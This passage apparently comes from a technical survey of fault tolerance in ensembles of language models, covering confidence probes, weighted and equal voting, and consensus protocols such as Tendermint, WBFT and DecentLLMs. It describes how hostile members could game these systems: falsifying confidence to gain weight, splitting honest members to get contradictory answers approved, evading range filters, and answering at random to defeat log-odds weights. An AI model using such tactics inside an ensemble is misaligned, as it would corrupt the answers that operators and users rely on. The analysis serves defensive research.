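The confidence can come from either of two probes. In what Zheng and colleagues call the prompt-level probe, the prompt asks the model to state its confidence as a number from 0.00 to 1.00 and explains what each of five ranges means. The hidden-level probe averages one layer's activations over all the tokens of the answer, compresses the result to 256 numbers and feeds these to a logistic regression trained on right and wrong answers. In tests on single answers, the hidden-level probe classified answers as right or wrong with 84% to 85% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. XSTest checks whether models can tell harmless questions from harmful ones, and a typical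 question is how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. On this test, the probe's accuracy was 93% to 95%.

The main experiment used ten questions from each dataset. The table shows the percentage of the seven members that answered correctly before and after the procedure.

| Network | GSM8K, stated confidence | XSTest, stated confidence | Either dataset, activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
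| Fully connected | 70.0 → 90.0 | 25.7 → 30.0 | 14.3 → 100 |
| Star, strong member in the centre | 61.4 → 100 | 21.4 → 42.9 | 14.3 → 100 |
| Random | 64.3 → 91.4 | 24.3 → 22.9 | 14.3 → 57.1 |
| Layered | 65.7 → 78.6 | 30.0 → 35.7 | 14.3 → 57.1 |
| Tree | 58.6 → 72.9 | 20.0 → 8.6 | 14.3 → 57.1 |
| Chain | 70.0 → 81.4 | 31.4 → 31.4 | 14.3 → 42.9 |
| Star, weak member in the centre | 67.1 → 68.6 | 17.1 → 4.3 | 14.3 → 28.6 |

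The "Byzantine" members were weaker models, not hostile ones. The stated-confidence tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the weak model alongside one GPT-4o mini, and the activation tests used Llama 3 8B alongside one Llama 3.1 8B. Zheng and colleagues prompted weak and strong models alike for a proper answer. They also picked the questions so that the strong model would do well and the weak one badly.

Even so, the weak members were often right. On the fully connected network, 70% of the initial GSM8K answers were correct. Even if the strong member was always right, the other six were right 65% of the time, so an equal-weight vote would probably have answered most of these questions correctly too.

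The activation tests had a more extreme starting point, with an initial accuracy of 14.3%, or one member in seven. The strong model was therefore right on all ten questions, and the six weak members were wrong on all ten. But those six were copies of one model, run with little or no randomness, so their answers and probe scores should have been nearly identical. The test then amounts to checking whether one Llama 3.1 answer gets a higher probe score than one Llama 3 answer. The Llama 3.1 answer scored higher on all ten questions in each dataset, so the group's final answer was always right on every network. Ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The result also held with 14 weak members out of 15, but adding copies of the same model hardly makes the task harder.

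The figures in the last column are lower mostly because of the shape of the network. Only the strong member's direct neighbours copy its answer in the first stage. On a fully connected network, all six other members are its neighbours, but in the middle of a chain it has only two, so three of the seven members end up right, or 42.9%.

The 20-point gain from stated confidence on the fully connected network is measured against the average member, not against a vote. An earlier experiment in the same paper is a better comparison. It used the same models and questions, but the members exchanged answers over several rounds without confidence scores. On the fully connected network, the group's final GSM8K answer was right on nine of ten questions with or without the scores. On XSTest, it was right on eight of ten without them and three of ten with them. On the other GSM8K networks, stated confidence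 added one to three correct answers out of ten. The XSTest prompt may be part of the problem, since it has the model rate how sure it is that it should answer at all, rather than how likely its answer is to be right.

The second stage of the rule has a more basic weakness, because it compares the average confidence in each answer and ignores how many members gave it. Suppose six members answer that the lease forbids subletting, each with confidence 0.95, and one answers that it allows it, with confidence 1.00. The averages are 0.95 and 1.00, so the lone member's answer wins. On a fully connected network it wins even sooner, because the other six members adopt it in the first stage.

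Averaging discards the evidence from independent agreement. If the lone member states 0.99 instead, it still wins under CP-WBFT. But if all the stated confidences were accurate and the errors independent, the odds in favour of the six would be $19^6/99$, or about 475,000 to one.

### Gaining weight by claiming confidence

A hostile member can exploit any rule that relies on the confidence it reports. Suppose the honest members of a seven-member ensemble all give the right answer with confidence 0.80, while the hostile members agree on a wrong answer and claim confidence 0.9999.

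| Rule | Honest votes that equal one hostile vote | Hostile members tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 3 |
| Weight equal to confidence | 1.25 | 3 |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues' weights, *T* = 1 | 1.22 | 3 |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues' weights, *T* = 0.1 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Log-odds of the confidence | 6.6 | 0 |
| Highest average confidence (CP-WBFT) | no number is enough | 0 |

The rules that benefit most from accurate confidence are also the easiest to exploit. When weights equal confidence, a hostile member gains little, but hostile members can still win if honest members express doubt. For example, three hostile members outweigh four honest ones if the honest members state a confidence of 0.70 instead of 0.80. Repeated samples from one trusted model avoid this problem because the operator measures the confidence of every sample in the same way and none of the samples comes from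 a hostile member.

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to falsify, since a hostile member only has to write a larger number. Stan and Napoletano's own voting method ignores it. When they shuffled the stated confidences across 4,500 trials, none of the results changed. The operator can measure response length and hedging words directly, but a hostile member can control these too by writing short, firm answers.

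Token probabilities and activations are harder to falsify if the operator runs the model. If a member runs on someone else's server, whoever controls it can return any numbers they want. The operator must also run the probe, because a score that a member reports from its own probe is just another stated confidence. These requirements rule out models available only as an online service, so Zheng and colleagues used the activation probe on Llama models and stated confidence on OpenAI's.

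Even an operator-run probe may miss a hostile member. Zheng and colleagues trained their probe on the ordinary mistakes of models meant to answer correctly. They did not test it on a model trained or instructed to give wrong answers, which may have different activations.

Another option is to check each member's confidence against the other members' answers. In *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026) favour outputs that combine high confidence with little divergence from the other models, and report consistent improvements across benchmarks and model combinations. This should make it harder for a lone member to win by claiming certainty, although their work addresses mismatched tokens and uneven expertise, not hostile members. Several hostile members could still pass the check by giving the same answer.

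## Weights assigned by other members in consensus protocols

If seven companies each run one of the seven models, they may not trust anyone to count the votes. The members then have to exchange votes and agree on a result themselves, like the generals described by Lamport and colleagues, using a procedure called a consensus protocol. Consensus protocols are best known for their use in blockchains, which are transaction records that many computers keep jointly.

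Tendermint, a widely used protocol, has secured the Cosmos Hub blockchain since 2019. It has no vote collector (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, *SoK*, 2026). Each member signs its votes and passes on the votes it receives. A member commits to an answer, or treats it as final, once it has seen votes for it from a quorum. In Tendermint, a quorum is any group with more than two thirds of the votes.

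### Why a quorum needs two thirds

Suppose *f* of *n* members are hostile and a quorum has *q* members. Hostile members may refuse to vote, and the others can't tell a silent member from a slow one. The honest members must therefore be able to form a quorum by themselves, so *q* can be at most *n* − *f*.

A quorum must also be large enough that two different answers can't both get one. Two groups of *q* members have at least 2*q* − *n* members in common. An honest member votes only once per round, so two groups that share an honest member can't have voted for different answers. To guarantee a shared honest member, the overlap must be larger than *f*. The two conditions together give

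$$2(n-f)-n \;\ge\; 2q-n \;>\; f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n > 3f.$$

This is the generals' bound of 3*f* + 1 members. In *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Liskov (2010) gives essentially this reasoning for PBFT and sums up the principle as "we can trust the group but not the individuals". Liskov's group at MIT developed PBFT in the late 1990s as the first practical protocol for Byzantine faults. It has 3*f* + 1 members and quorums of 2*f* + 1, so any two quorums share at least *f* + 1 members.

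With seven members, *f* is 2 and a quorum has five members. Any two quorums share at least three members, at least one of whom is honest. If three members are hostile, two quorums may share no honest member. Suppose two honest members think the lease allows subletting and the other two think it doesn't. The hostile members tell the first pair that they vote yes and the second pair that they vote no. Each pair then sees five votes for its own answer and commits to it.

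A single round of voting is not enough, because one member may see a quorum that late messages hide from the others. Tendermint therefore has two votes per round:

1. One member proposes an answer. The members take turns in this role.
2. Each member that accepts the proposal sends a first vote for it to the others.
3. A member that sees a quorum of first votes sends a second vote and locks onto the answer. In later rounds it supports only that answer, unless it sees that another has since won a quorum of first votes.
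4. A member that sees a quorum of second votes commits to the answer.

If too few votes arrive in time, a new round starts with the next proposer. Once any honest member commits to an answer, enough others have locked onto it that no different answer can win a later round.

As with the generals, the members can agree on a wrong answer. On a blockchain, each member can run a program that checks whether a proposed block of transactions is valid, for example whether each payer has the money, but no such check exists for the lease question.

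### The same argument with weights

In Tendermint, a member's votes count in proportion to the money it has deposited, part of which it loses if someone proves that it signed contradictory votes. A quorum is then any group with more than two thirds of the total weight *W*. If *A* and *B* are two quorums and *w* denotes a group's weight, then

$$w(A\cap B) \;\ge\; w(A)+w(B)-W \;>\; \tfrac{2}{3}W+\tfrac{2}{3}W-W \;=\; \tfrac{1}{3}W.$$

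Any two quorums that each hold more than two thirds of the total weight overlap in more than a third of it. If the hostile members hold less than a third, the overlap must include an honest member. The honest members then hold more than two thirds and can form a quorum alone. *The latest gossip on BFT consensus* (Buchman, Kwon and Milosevic, 2018) bases its correctness proof for Tendermint on this overlap. The condition limits the total weight of the hostile members but not their number.

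In the ensemble with two members at 90% accuracy and five at 60%, the log-odds weights give each strong member 34.2% of the total and the five weak members 31.6% between them. The protocol can therefore withstand all five weak members being hostile, but not one strong member. If a strong member goes offline, the group can't decide anything, because the other six hold only 65.8%. With equal weights, the protocol could withstand any two members being hostile or offline, so the weights that are best for accuracy can make it more vulnerable to faults.

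The argument also requires all members to use the same weights. If they use different ones, two groups can each hold two thirds of the weight, as their own members count it, and have no honest member in common.

Before blockchains existed, Gifford (1979) used weighted quorums in *Weighted Voting for Replicated Data* to keep several copies of a file consistent. Each copy has a number of votes. A program must reach copies that together have at least *r* votes to read the file and at least *w* votes to change it, where *r* + *w* exceeds the total number of votes. Any group of copies with enough votes for reading therefore includes at least one with the latest change, and version numbers show which copies are current.

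In one of Gifford's examples, a local server has two votes and two remote servers have one each. Reading requires *r* = 2 votes and writing requires *w* = 3, so a user can read from the local server alone, but a change must reach the local server and at least one remote server. If each server is unavailable 1% of the time, reading is impossible about 0.02% of the time and writing about 1%. Gifford advised giving reliable copies more votes, and noted that giving one copy all the votes makes the system completely centralized.

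Gifford's copies can be unavailable or out of date, but they don't misreport their contents, so two quorums need to share only one copy. If some members are hostile, the members that two quorums share must have more total weight than all the hostile members, so the threshold rises to two thirds.

### How WBFT sets and uses weights

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, apply weighted quorums to language models. Their protocol is called WBFT and is separate from CP-WBFT, which weights votes by confidence. The members score each other, and the weight that member *i* gives to member *j* in round *r* is

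$$W^r_{i,j} = \alpha\,\frac{Q^r_{i,j}}{\sum_k Q^r_{i,k}} + \beta\,\frac{T^r_{i,j}}{\sum_k T^r_{i,k}}, \qquad \alpha+\beta=1.$$

*Q* is a score for the quality of the member's answers and *T* is a score for its trustworthiness. Each member's weights add up to 1.

The member that receives a user's question becomes the leader. To save time, an algorithm sorts the models into clusters by trust and speed, and only one model from each cluster votes. The voters then go through two phases.

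1. **Prepare.** The leader answers the question and sends its answer to the others, the followers. Each follower writes its own answer and compares the two. It votes 0 if it considers its own answer better and 1 otherwise, and returns the vote with its own answer. If the votes of 1, including the leader's own, hold more than two thirds of the weight, the leader produces a cryptographic proof of approval.
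2. **Commit.** The leader sends the proof to the followers, which check it and confirm. If the confirmations also exceed two thirds of the weight, the leader records its answer on a blockchain and returns it to the user.

After each round, the leader can use the followers' answers and votes to adjust their scores.

Unlike members in a weighted vote on the answer, followers can only accept or reject what the leader proposes, and each compares the leader's answer with its own rather than with the best one available. Suppose seven members with equal weights rank their answers the same way, and the leader's is third best. The leader and the four members with worse answers approve it, so it wins with five of seven votes.

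The leader counts votes using the weights it assigns, including the one it gives itself. Each leader keeps a separate chain of answers, so leaders with different weights don't produce conflicting records in the same chain. But a hostile leader has a reason to favour itself, and hostile members can give each other high scores.

### The evidence for WBFT

Luo and colleagues' main result is that WBFT has higher "consensus security" than three other protocols, including PBFT. They define consensus security as the probability that members holding more than two thirds of the weight approve an answer, whether or not it is right. If every follower approved everything, consensus security would be 100%, even with a leader that always answered wrongly. Hostile members also raise consensus security when they approve a hostile leader's answer.

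For *n* members that each approve with probability *p*, and weights with variance σ², they approximate this probability as

$$P \approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}-p}{\sqrt{np\sigma^2+\tfrac{1}{n}p(1-p)}}\right),$$

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. In their simulations with *p* = 0.9, the other protocols already passed the threshold more than 98% of the time, and WBFT improved on them by 1.2%. (By simple counting, ten equal votes pass it 98.7% of the time.) Luo and colleagues explain the gain by WBFT's suppression of malicious members' voting power. But the formula treats weights and approvals as independent, so a member with a large weight is no more likely to vote honestly than one with a small weight. There are no malicious members in it for the weights to suppress.

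The formula also contradicts a reported trend. Luo and colleagues found that consensus security rose when trust was spread more unevenly, and they say the formula predicts this because the average trust weight, 0.1, is below two thirds. But the formula compares two thirds with *p*, not with the average weight. When *p* is above two thirds, more unequal weights make approval less likely, because the outcome depends on fewer members.

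Luo and colleagues drew the trust scores in these simulations from normal distributions with a mean of 0.1, restricted to values between 0 and 1, instead of getting them from other members. They left the measurement of trust outside the scope of their study. The simulations therefore don't test whether models can recognize a hostile peer, which the weights depend on.

The safety proof also has a gap. It assumes *n* = 3*f* + 1 members, at most *f* of them hostile, and gives a quorum a weight of (2*f* + 1)/*n*. This is the overlap argument for equal votes, with each member's weight set to 1/*n*. For unequal weights, the proof would have to assume that the hostile members hold less than a third of the total weight, which a limit on their number doesn't guarantee.

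Luo and colleagues published quality weights for ten models, all of them now old. Fifteen volunteers scored the models from 0 to 100.

| Model | Average score | Quality weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 88.7 | 0.206 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 0.175 |
| Kimi | 83.3 | 0.147 |
| Hunyuan-Large | 82.3 | 0.124 |
| ERNIE Bot 4.0 | 80.8 | 0.088 |
| Doubao Pro 4k | 80.8 | 0.088 |
| WizardLM 2 | 79.7 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3.3 | 78.6 | 0.040 |
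| Gemini 2 Flash | 78.6 | 0.040 |
| SparkDesk V4.0 | 77.6 | 0.027 |

If these were the only weights, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o would together hold 0.381, more than a third. With equal weights, exceeding a third would take four of the ten models. If Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o were hostile, they could block every decision, since the other eight hold only 0.619. They could also get two contradictory answers approved. Suppose Qwen 2.5 is the leader and sends one answer to Kimi, Hunyuan and Llama, and another to the remaining five honest models. If each group approves the answer it receives and the hostile pair approves both, the first answer gets 0.692 of the weight and the second gets 0.689.

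The weights also have an advantage: the protocol could withstand faults in the five lightest models, which together hold 0.26 of the total weight, while equal weights would let it withstand faults in any three. The quality score is only one component of the weight. If all ten models had equal trust scores and α were one half, the two heaviest would hold 0.29, and it would take three models to exceed a third.

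The weights exaggerate small differences in quality. The best score is only 14% higher than the worst, but the corresponding weight is 7.6 times as large. Luo and colleagues standardize the scores first, so each weight depends on how a model's score compares with the others, relative to the group's spread. Ten models whose scores differed by a tenth as much would get the same weights. The scores are also noisy, since individual volunteers gave Kimi anything from 74 to 93.

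Two further tests measured answer quality. In the first, the same 15 volunteers rated WBFT's answers 20.5% higher than those of a randomly chosen single model and 8.8% higher than those of a group of models without the protocol. But the quality weights came from the same set of questions, so they already favoured the models these volunteers preferred. In the second, four models wrote instructions for avoiding a collision in 20 traffic accidents and voted on each other's proposals. The volunteers gave the winning instructions an average score of 92.25, compared with 86 to 88 for the individual models. This suggests that models can pick out the better instructions, but the test had no equal-weight vote for comparison, so it doesn't show that the weights helped.

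WBFT was also 27% to 83% faster than the other protocols in simulated wireless networks. Much of this speedup probably has little to do with weights, since the protocol also reduces the number of voters and starts each round before the previous one has finished.

### DecentLLMs and the geometric median

Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, criticizes protocols with a leader, including WBFT, because they may accept a mediocre answer when better ones exist and because each hostile leader can waste a round. In Jo's leaderless alternative, DecentLLMs, models called workers each answer the question, and other models called evaluators score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as logical consistency and agreement with known facts. The protocol combines the evaluators' scores for each answer and picks the answer with the highest combined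 score.

Each evaluator's scores for an answer form a list of five numbers, $A^k$. The protocol combines the lists by their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$s = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{k} \lVert z - A^k \rVert.$$

With a single criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median. An evaluator that gives an extreme score can move an average as far as the scale allows, but it has much less effect on the geometric median, because each evaluator's pull on the result is equally strong however far away its scores are. All evaluators have equal weight, so nobody has to decide in advance which ones to trust. The method needs a majority of evaluators to be honest, rather than two thirds, but it assumes that every message arrives within a known time, which Tendermint does not.

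On 100 problems from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Jo compares this with 64 for a protocol with a two-thirds quorum and 50 for one with a majority quorum, but did not run those protocols in full. The comparison assumes that the leader always has roughly the worst answer that could still pass, which with nine workers is the fourth or fifth best. A real leader would often have a better answer. Jo also did not compare DecentLLMs with a plurality vote among the workers, which would be easy to run on multiple-choice questions. The evaluators included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, while the workers were small open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, so the evaluators might have scored higher by answering the questions themselves.

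Reaching consensus took about 221 seconds regardless of how many members were hostile. In the protocols with a leader, the time grew with the number of hostile members, assuming that each of them became leader in turn. One use that Luo and colleagues propose for WBFT is to let self-driving cars agree within milliseconds on how to avoid an accident, and even 221 seconds is far too slow for that.

To test robustness, Jo took one question with eight honest evaluators and added hostile ones, which gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to all the others. The protocol still chose a correct answer with six hostile evaluators but chose the hostile answer with seven, although honest evaluators were still the majority. This is probably because the hostile evaluators gave identical scores, while the honest evaluators' differences partly cancelled out. An ordinary median of each answer's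 total score would have done better here. Using Jo's published scores, the two best answers, both correct, would each have had a median of 66, compared with 39 for the hostile answer.

The hostile answers in these experiments were easy to spot because they contained advertisements and altered numbers. Honest mistakes were harder to spot. In the same example with one hostile evaluator, a wrong answer from an honest worker got a combined score of 83.0, while two correct answers got 80.4 and 55.6.

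### Whether models reach agreement at all

In WBFT and DecentLLMs, models judge answers but ordinary software counts the votes and scores. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested what happens when the models must reach agreement by themselves. Each model started with a random whole number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round it sent the others a number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success if all honest models had the same number and that number was one of their starting values.

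The models succeeded in 41.6% of 600 games without hostile members. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four models to 33.3% with sixteen. Mentioning in the prompt that hostile members might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were present.

A program could solve this version of the game after one exchange of messages by having every member adopt the lowest number. The problem is therefore easy, and the poor results reflect the models' limited ability to coordinate. Both models are small and no longer recent, so current models may well do better.

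Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile members to eight honest ones. The groups succeeded even less often, but most failed games ran out of time, and the honest models seldom stopped on an invalid result. The hostile members had to send the same message to everyone, which made this an easier form of attack to withstand.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, played a similar game with 15 honest copies of Llama 3.2 3B and added a classical safeguard. Before a model sees the other members' numbers, a program removes the *f* highest and the *f* lowest, where *f* is the number of hostile members. With two hostile members, the honest models agreed in one of ten games without this filter and in all ten with it. With four, they agreed in three of ten without it and in all ten with it. The filter also worked when *f* was set too high, which matters because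 an operator rarely knows the true number of hostile members.

The hostile members in this test proposed numbers towards the ends of the range, where the filter was certain to catch them. Anand and Pappas point out that a hostile member could escape the filter by proposing a number within the honest range. The filter also only works if the proposals can be put in order, which is easy with numbers but not with written answers.

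## Equal and weighted votes with persistently wrong members

Persistent faults are the easiest to handle because graded questions reveal them. Stan and Napoletano made the most direct comparison of equal and weighted votes under such faults. They applied both kinds of rule to the same three models, first with all three honest and then with one or two hostile.

### The three-model test

The members were Google's Gemma 3 27B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. All three are small and well behind the current frontier. They judged 1,500 claims as true or false and answered 300 yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research from PubMedQA and 500 four-option questions from MMLU. Each task was run three times. Each model first answered alone. In two further rounds it saw the others' answers and could propose an answer again, concede to another member or challenge one.

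The equal-weight vote counts only the first answers. The weighted rules also use the later moves, but they record only which answer each move supports or rejects, not its argument.

The simpler weighted rule gives each member a single reliability $r_i$, the share of its moves on graded questions that favoured the right answer. It then computes

$$\mu_i = b + \kappa\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad w_i = \log\frac{\mu_i}{1-\mu_i},$$

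where $\bar r$ is the average reliability of the three members and $\mu_i$ must stay between 0.05 and 0.95. This is the log-odds weight with $\mu_i$ in place of the member's measured accuracy. The base *b* lies between 0.52 and 0.60, and κ, which is between 0 and 4, sets how strongly differences in reliability count. Stan and Napoletano choose both by trying each combination on graded questions that they left out of the fit. Unlike an ordinary log-odds weight, this one depends on the other members, through the average. When a member makes several moves on one question, each further move in the same direction adds less than the one before.

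The fuller version replaces the single reliability with a confusion matrix, as full Dawid-Skene estimation does, but learns the matrix from graded questions. The matrix shows which wrong answers a member tends to give as well as how often it is wrong. Stan and Napoletano report that about 25 graded questions are enough for either version.

### Where the fault-free gain comes from

With all three members honest, the weighted rules were slightly better on true-or-false claims and slightly worse on questions with more options.

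| Accuracy, no hostile members | Claims | PubMedQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight vote | 0.734 | 0.619 | 0.770 |
| One reliability per member | 0.751 | 0.614 | 0.764 |
| Confusion matrix per member | 0.758 | 0.604 | 0.762 |

The gain of 1.7 points on claims is too large to be chance (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 2.4 points), but it is odd because an ordinary log-odds vote would have picked the majority answer every time. The members' reliabilities on claims were 0.738, 0.684 and 0.678, which give log-odds weights of 1.04, 0.77 and 0.74, and any two of these weights outweigh the third.

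The formula for $\mu_i$ explains the puzzle, because it magnifies small differences around a base close to one half. With *b* = 0.55 and κ = 2, for example, the three weights become 0.515, 0.072 and 0.024, so Gemma outvotes the other two combined. Most of the combinations that Stan and Napoletano tried have this effect. The measured accuracy fits this explanation, since the best member alone scored 0.744, statistically tied with the weighted rule's 0.751.

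The later rounds contributed almost nothing to the gain. The weighted rule already scored 0.748 with first answers only. Across the 4,500 cases, the later rounds changed 185 of its decisions from wrong to right and 168 from right to wrong.

An operator with only 25 graded questions cannot count on this gain. At 70% accuracy, the standard error on 25 questions is 9 points, which is larger than the best member's lead of 5 to 6 points over the others. In a separate test with 25 graded questions, the simpler rule scored 0.707 on claims and the fuller one scored 0.741. An equal-weight vote among the members that had done better than chance scored 0.721.

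Weighting also produced better calibrated probabilities. Treating the winner's share of the votes as a probability makes a unanimous vote a certainty, yet unanimous votes were wrong 18% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on claims was 0.160 for the vote share and 0.016 for the simpler weighted rule. Weights aren't necessary for this benefit, since a standard correction of the vote share, fitted on graded questions, reduced its gap to 0.006.

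### One or two hostile members out of three

For the hostile runs, Stan and Napoletano told each hostile member the right answer and instructed it to argue for the most defensible wrong one. They also told it to challenge anyone who defended the right answer, concede to its allies and otherwise behave like an ordinary member. The same members were hostile on every question, including the graded ones. They named a wrong answer in 87% to 100% of their first proposals, depending on the dataset and the number of hostile members.

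The comparison also included two other methods that use graded questions. Logistic stacking trains a logistic regression to predict the right answer from the members' moves. The exclusion rule drops every member whose accuracy on the graded questions is no better than chance and gives the rest equal votes.

| Accuracy with hostile members | Claims, 1 of 3 | Claims, 2 of 3 | PubMedQA, 1 of 3 | PubMedQA, 2 of 3 | MMLU, 1 of 3 | MMLU, 2 of 3 |
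|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight vote | 0.573 | 0.369 | 0.442 | 0.209 | 0.671 | 0.433 |
| One reliability per member | 0.794 | 0.734 | 0.608 | 0.471 | 0.733 | 0.698 |
| Confusion matrix per member | 0.812 | 0.892 | 0.744 | 0.840 | 0.752 | 0.721 |
| Logistic stacking | 0.814 | 0.865 | 0.722 | 0.753 | 0.813 | 0.743 |
| Exclusion | 0.751 | 0.661 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.767 | 0.683 |

All four rules that use graded questions beat the equal-weight vote in every column, mostly by a wide margin. (The equal-weight vote's 0.369 on claims is higher than one would expect when both hostile members are wrong 87% of the time, perhaps because some of them gave no usable first answer.)

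Twenty-five graded questions are plenty to tell a hostile member from an honest one. A hostile member that is wrong 87% of the time gets about three right, while an honest one gets about 17, so chance is very unlikely to make their scores similar. Ranking three honest members of similar quality takes far more questions.

A weighted vote can be correct even when most members are hostile, because it uses known answers to determine which side is wrong, and this cannot be determined from the votes alone. On the graded questions, the hostile members' reliability was about 0.2, so their weights were negative and their votes counted for the opposite answer.

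In one of the recorded cases, the claim was true and both hostile members argued that it was false. The hostile members had weights of −0.55 and −0.24, and the honest member had a weight of 1.12. The honest member said true, switched to false when a hostile member challenged it, and then switched back, so its moves added only 0.71 to the log odds in favour of true. Because the hostile members' weights were negative, their arguments for false added another 1.42, two thirds of the total. The resulting probability that the claim was true was 0.89.

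The fuller rule was more accurate with two hostile members (0.892) than with none (0.758). This can happen because a member that is wrong 87% of the time is right 87% of the time once its votes are reversed, which makes it more accurate than any honest member. If two such members and an honest one with 70% accuracy err independently, the majority after reversal is right with probability 0.92. When Stan and Napoletano applied the weighted rules to first answers only, both scored about 0.93. The scores based on all three rounds are lower because hostile members persuade honest ones to abandon right answers in the later rounds.

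But the hostile members were so reliably wrong only because they had access to the right answers. A real attacker that has to work out the answer itself will sometimes be mistaken and vote for the right answer by accident, so its reversed vote is only as accurate as the attacker's own answers. Reversal can still undo much of the damage, but there is no reason to expect an attack to make the ensemble more accurate than it was before.

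### Members that are wrong part of the time

The weighted vote is weakest against a member whose answers are neither reliably right nor reliably wrong. To measure this, Stan and Napoletano took the honest members' recorded moves and changed a fixed share of one member's to favour a wrong answer.

| Share of one member's moves changed | Equal-weight vote | One reliability per member |
|---|---|---|
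| 0% | 0.734 | 0.751 |
| 20% | 0.705 | 0.710 |
| 40% | 0.671 | 0.717 |
| 60% | 0.640 | 0.755 |
| 80% | 0.611 | 0.824 |
| 100% | 0.581 | 0.923 |

As the share of answers that become wrong rises, the equal-weight vote gets steadily worse, while the weighted vote dips and then recovers. A member that would otherwise be right 70% of the time falls to 50% when just under 30% of its answers become wrong, and at that point its vote carries no information. With two such members, the weighted vote's lowest score was 0.684, at a share of 40%, compared with 0.596 for the equal-weight vote.

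To see why, suppose that in the seven-member ensemble, the four honest members are each right 80% of the time on two-option questions and the three faulty members each have the accuracy in the first column. All errors are independent, the operator knows every member's accuracy, and a coin flip breaks ties.

| Accuracy of the three faulty members | Equal-weight vote | Faulty members excluded | Log-odds vote |
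|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.410 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| 20% | 0.626 | 0.896 | 0.967 |
| 50% | 0.848 | 0.896 | 0.896 |

If a member is always wrong, the operator can get the right answer by reversing its vote. Members with 80% accuracy that always report the opposite of their best guess are right 20% of the time, and reversing their votes restores the healthy ensemble's accuracy of 0.967. If the three faulty members are instead right 50% of the time, their weight is zero and the operator has lost three members. A hostile member therefore does the most damage to an equal-weight vote by always being wrong, but to a log-odds vote with correct weights by answering at random. This holds only if the member's accuracy stays the same as on the graded questions, and a sleeper's accuracy changes.

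A weak but honest member has much the same effect. Stan and Napoletano replaced one member with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model whose first answers were right about 43% of the time. The equal-weight vote then scored 0.684, the simpler weighted rule 0.705 and the fuller one 0.724. The simpler rule's score is no better than the 0.710 at the bottom of the dip, although Stan and Napoletano conclude that the dip occurs with partly hostile members and not with merely mediocre ones. In both cases, the ensemble has lost a useful member, and weighting can't make up for the loss.

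### Stacking, exclusion and other rivals

Logistic stacking did better than the simpler weighted rule in all six hostile conditions. The fuller rule clearly beat stacking on claims and PubMedQA when two of the three members were hostile, but the two methods were statistically tied on those datasets when only one was. Stacking beat the fuller rule on MMLU by 6 points with one hostile member and by 2 with two.

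This is probably because a confusion matrix needs answer labels that mean the same thing across questions. On PubMedQA, the matrix can capture a hostile member's tendency to answer "no" when the right answer is "yes". On MMLU, the letter C only marks a position in a list. Stan and Napoletano tested this explanation by shuffling the labels separately for each question. On PubMedQA with two hostile members, this lowered the fuller rule's accuracy from 0.840 to 0.740, slightly below stacking at 0.750. On MMLU it made almost no difference, since the letters had no stable meaning before the shuffle. An operator whose questions all have the same yes-or-no form, like the property manager's sublet question, could therefore expect the fuller rule to work well. For exam-style questions, stacking looks like the better choice.

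Excluding members near or below chance is simpler but helped less on claims, where reversing a wrong vote gives the right answer. With two hostile members, exclusion left only the honest member to decide, and accuracy was 0.661. When there are more options, ruling out one answer does not identify the right one, so exclusion loses less information. It beat the simpler weighted rule on PubMedQA with two hostile members (0.570 against 0.471), and it also beat the fuller rule on MMLU with one hostile member (0.767 against 0.752).

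Alternatively, a further model can read all the answers and write the final one. This did not protect the ensemble, even though the model used, GPT-4.1 mini, was stronger than any member. On claims, it scored 0.561 with one hostile member and 0.483 with two. It judged the arguments afresh on every question, and the hostile members' arguments were good, whereas the weighted rules ignore arguments and use only track records.

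Without faults, the most accurate method on claims used no ensemble. One model generates arguments for and against each claim, and another, again GPT-4.1 mini, rates them. This method's accuracy was 0.788, compared with 0.758 for the best vote. Hostile ensemble members cannot affect it, but its accuracy fell by 24 to 28 points when Stan and Napoletano made its argument generator hostile.

### Credibility scores in teams of models

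Other studies of weighted votes with hostile members mostly agree on the direction of the effect but find smaller gains. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, used teams of five in which three members were hostile. Each member has a credibility score $C_i$, which starts at a default value such as 0.5. After each question, a judge gives the team's answer a reward *r* between −1 and 1 and estimates each member's contribution $c_i$ to it. The score then changes to

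$$C_i\,(1 + \eta\, c_i\, r),$$

where η sets the speed of learning. A member that contributed a lot to a bad answer loses the most credibility. Scores never go below zero, so a hostile member can lose its influence, but its votes never become evidence for another answer.

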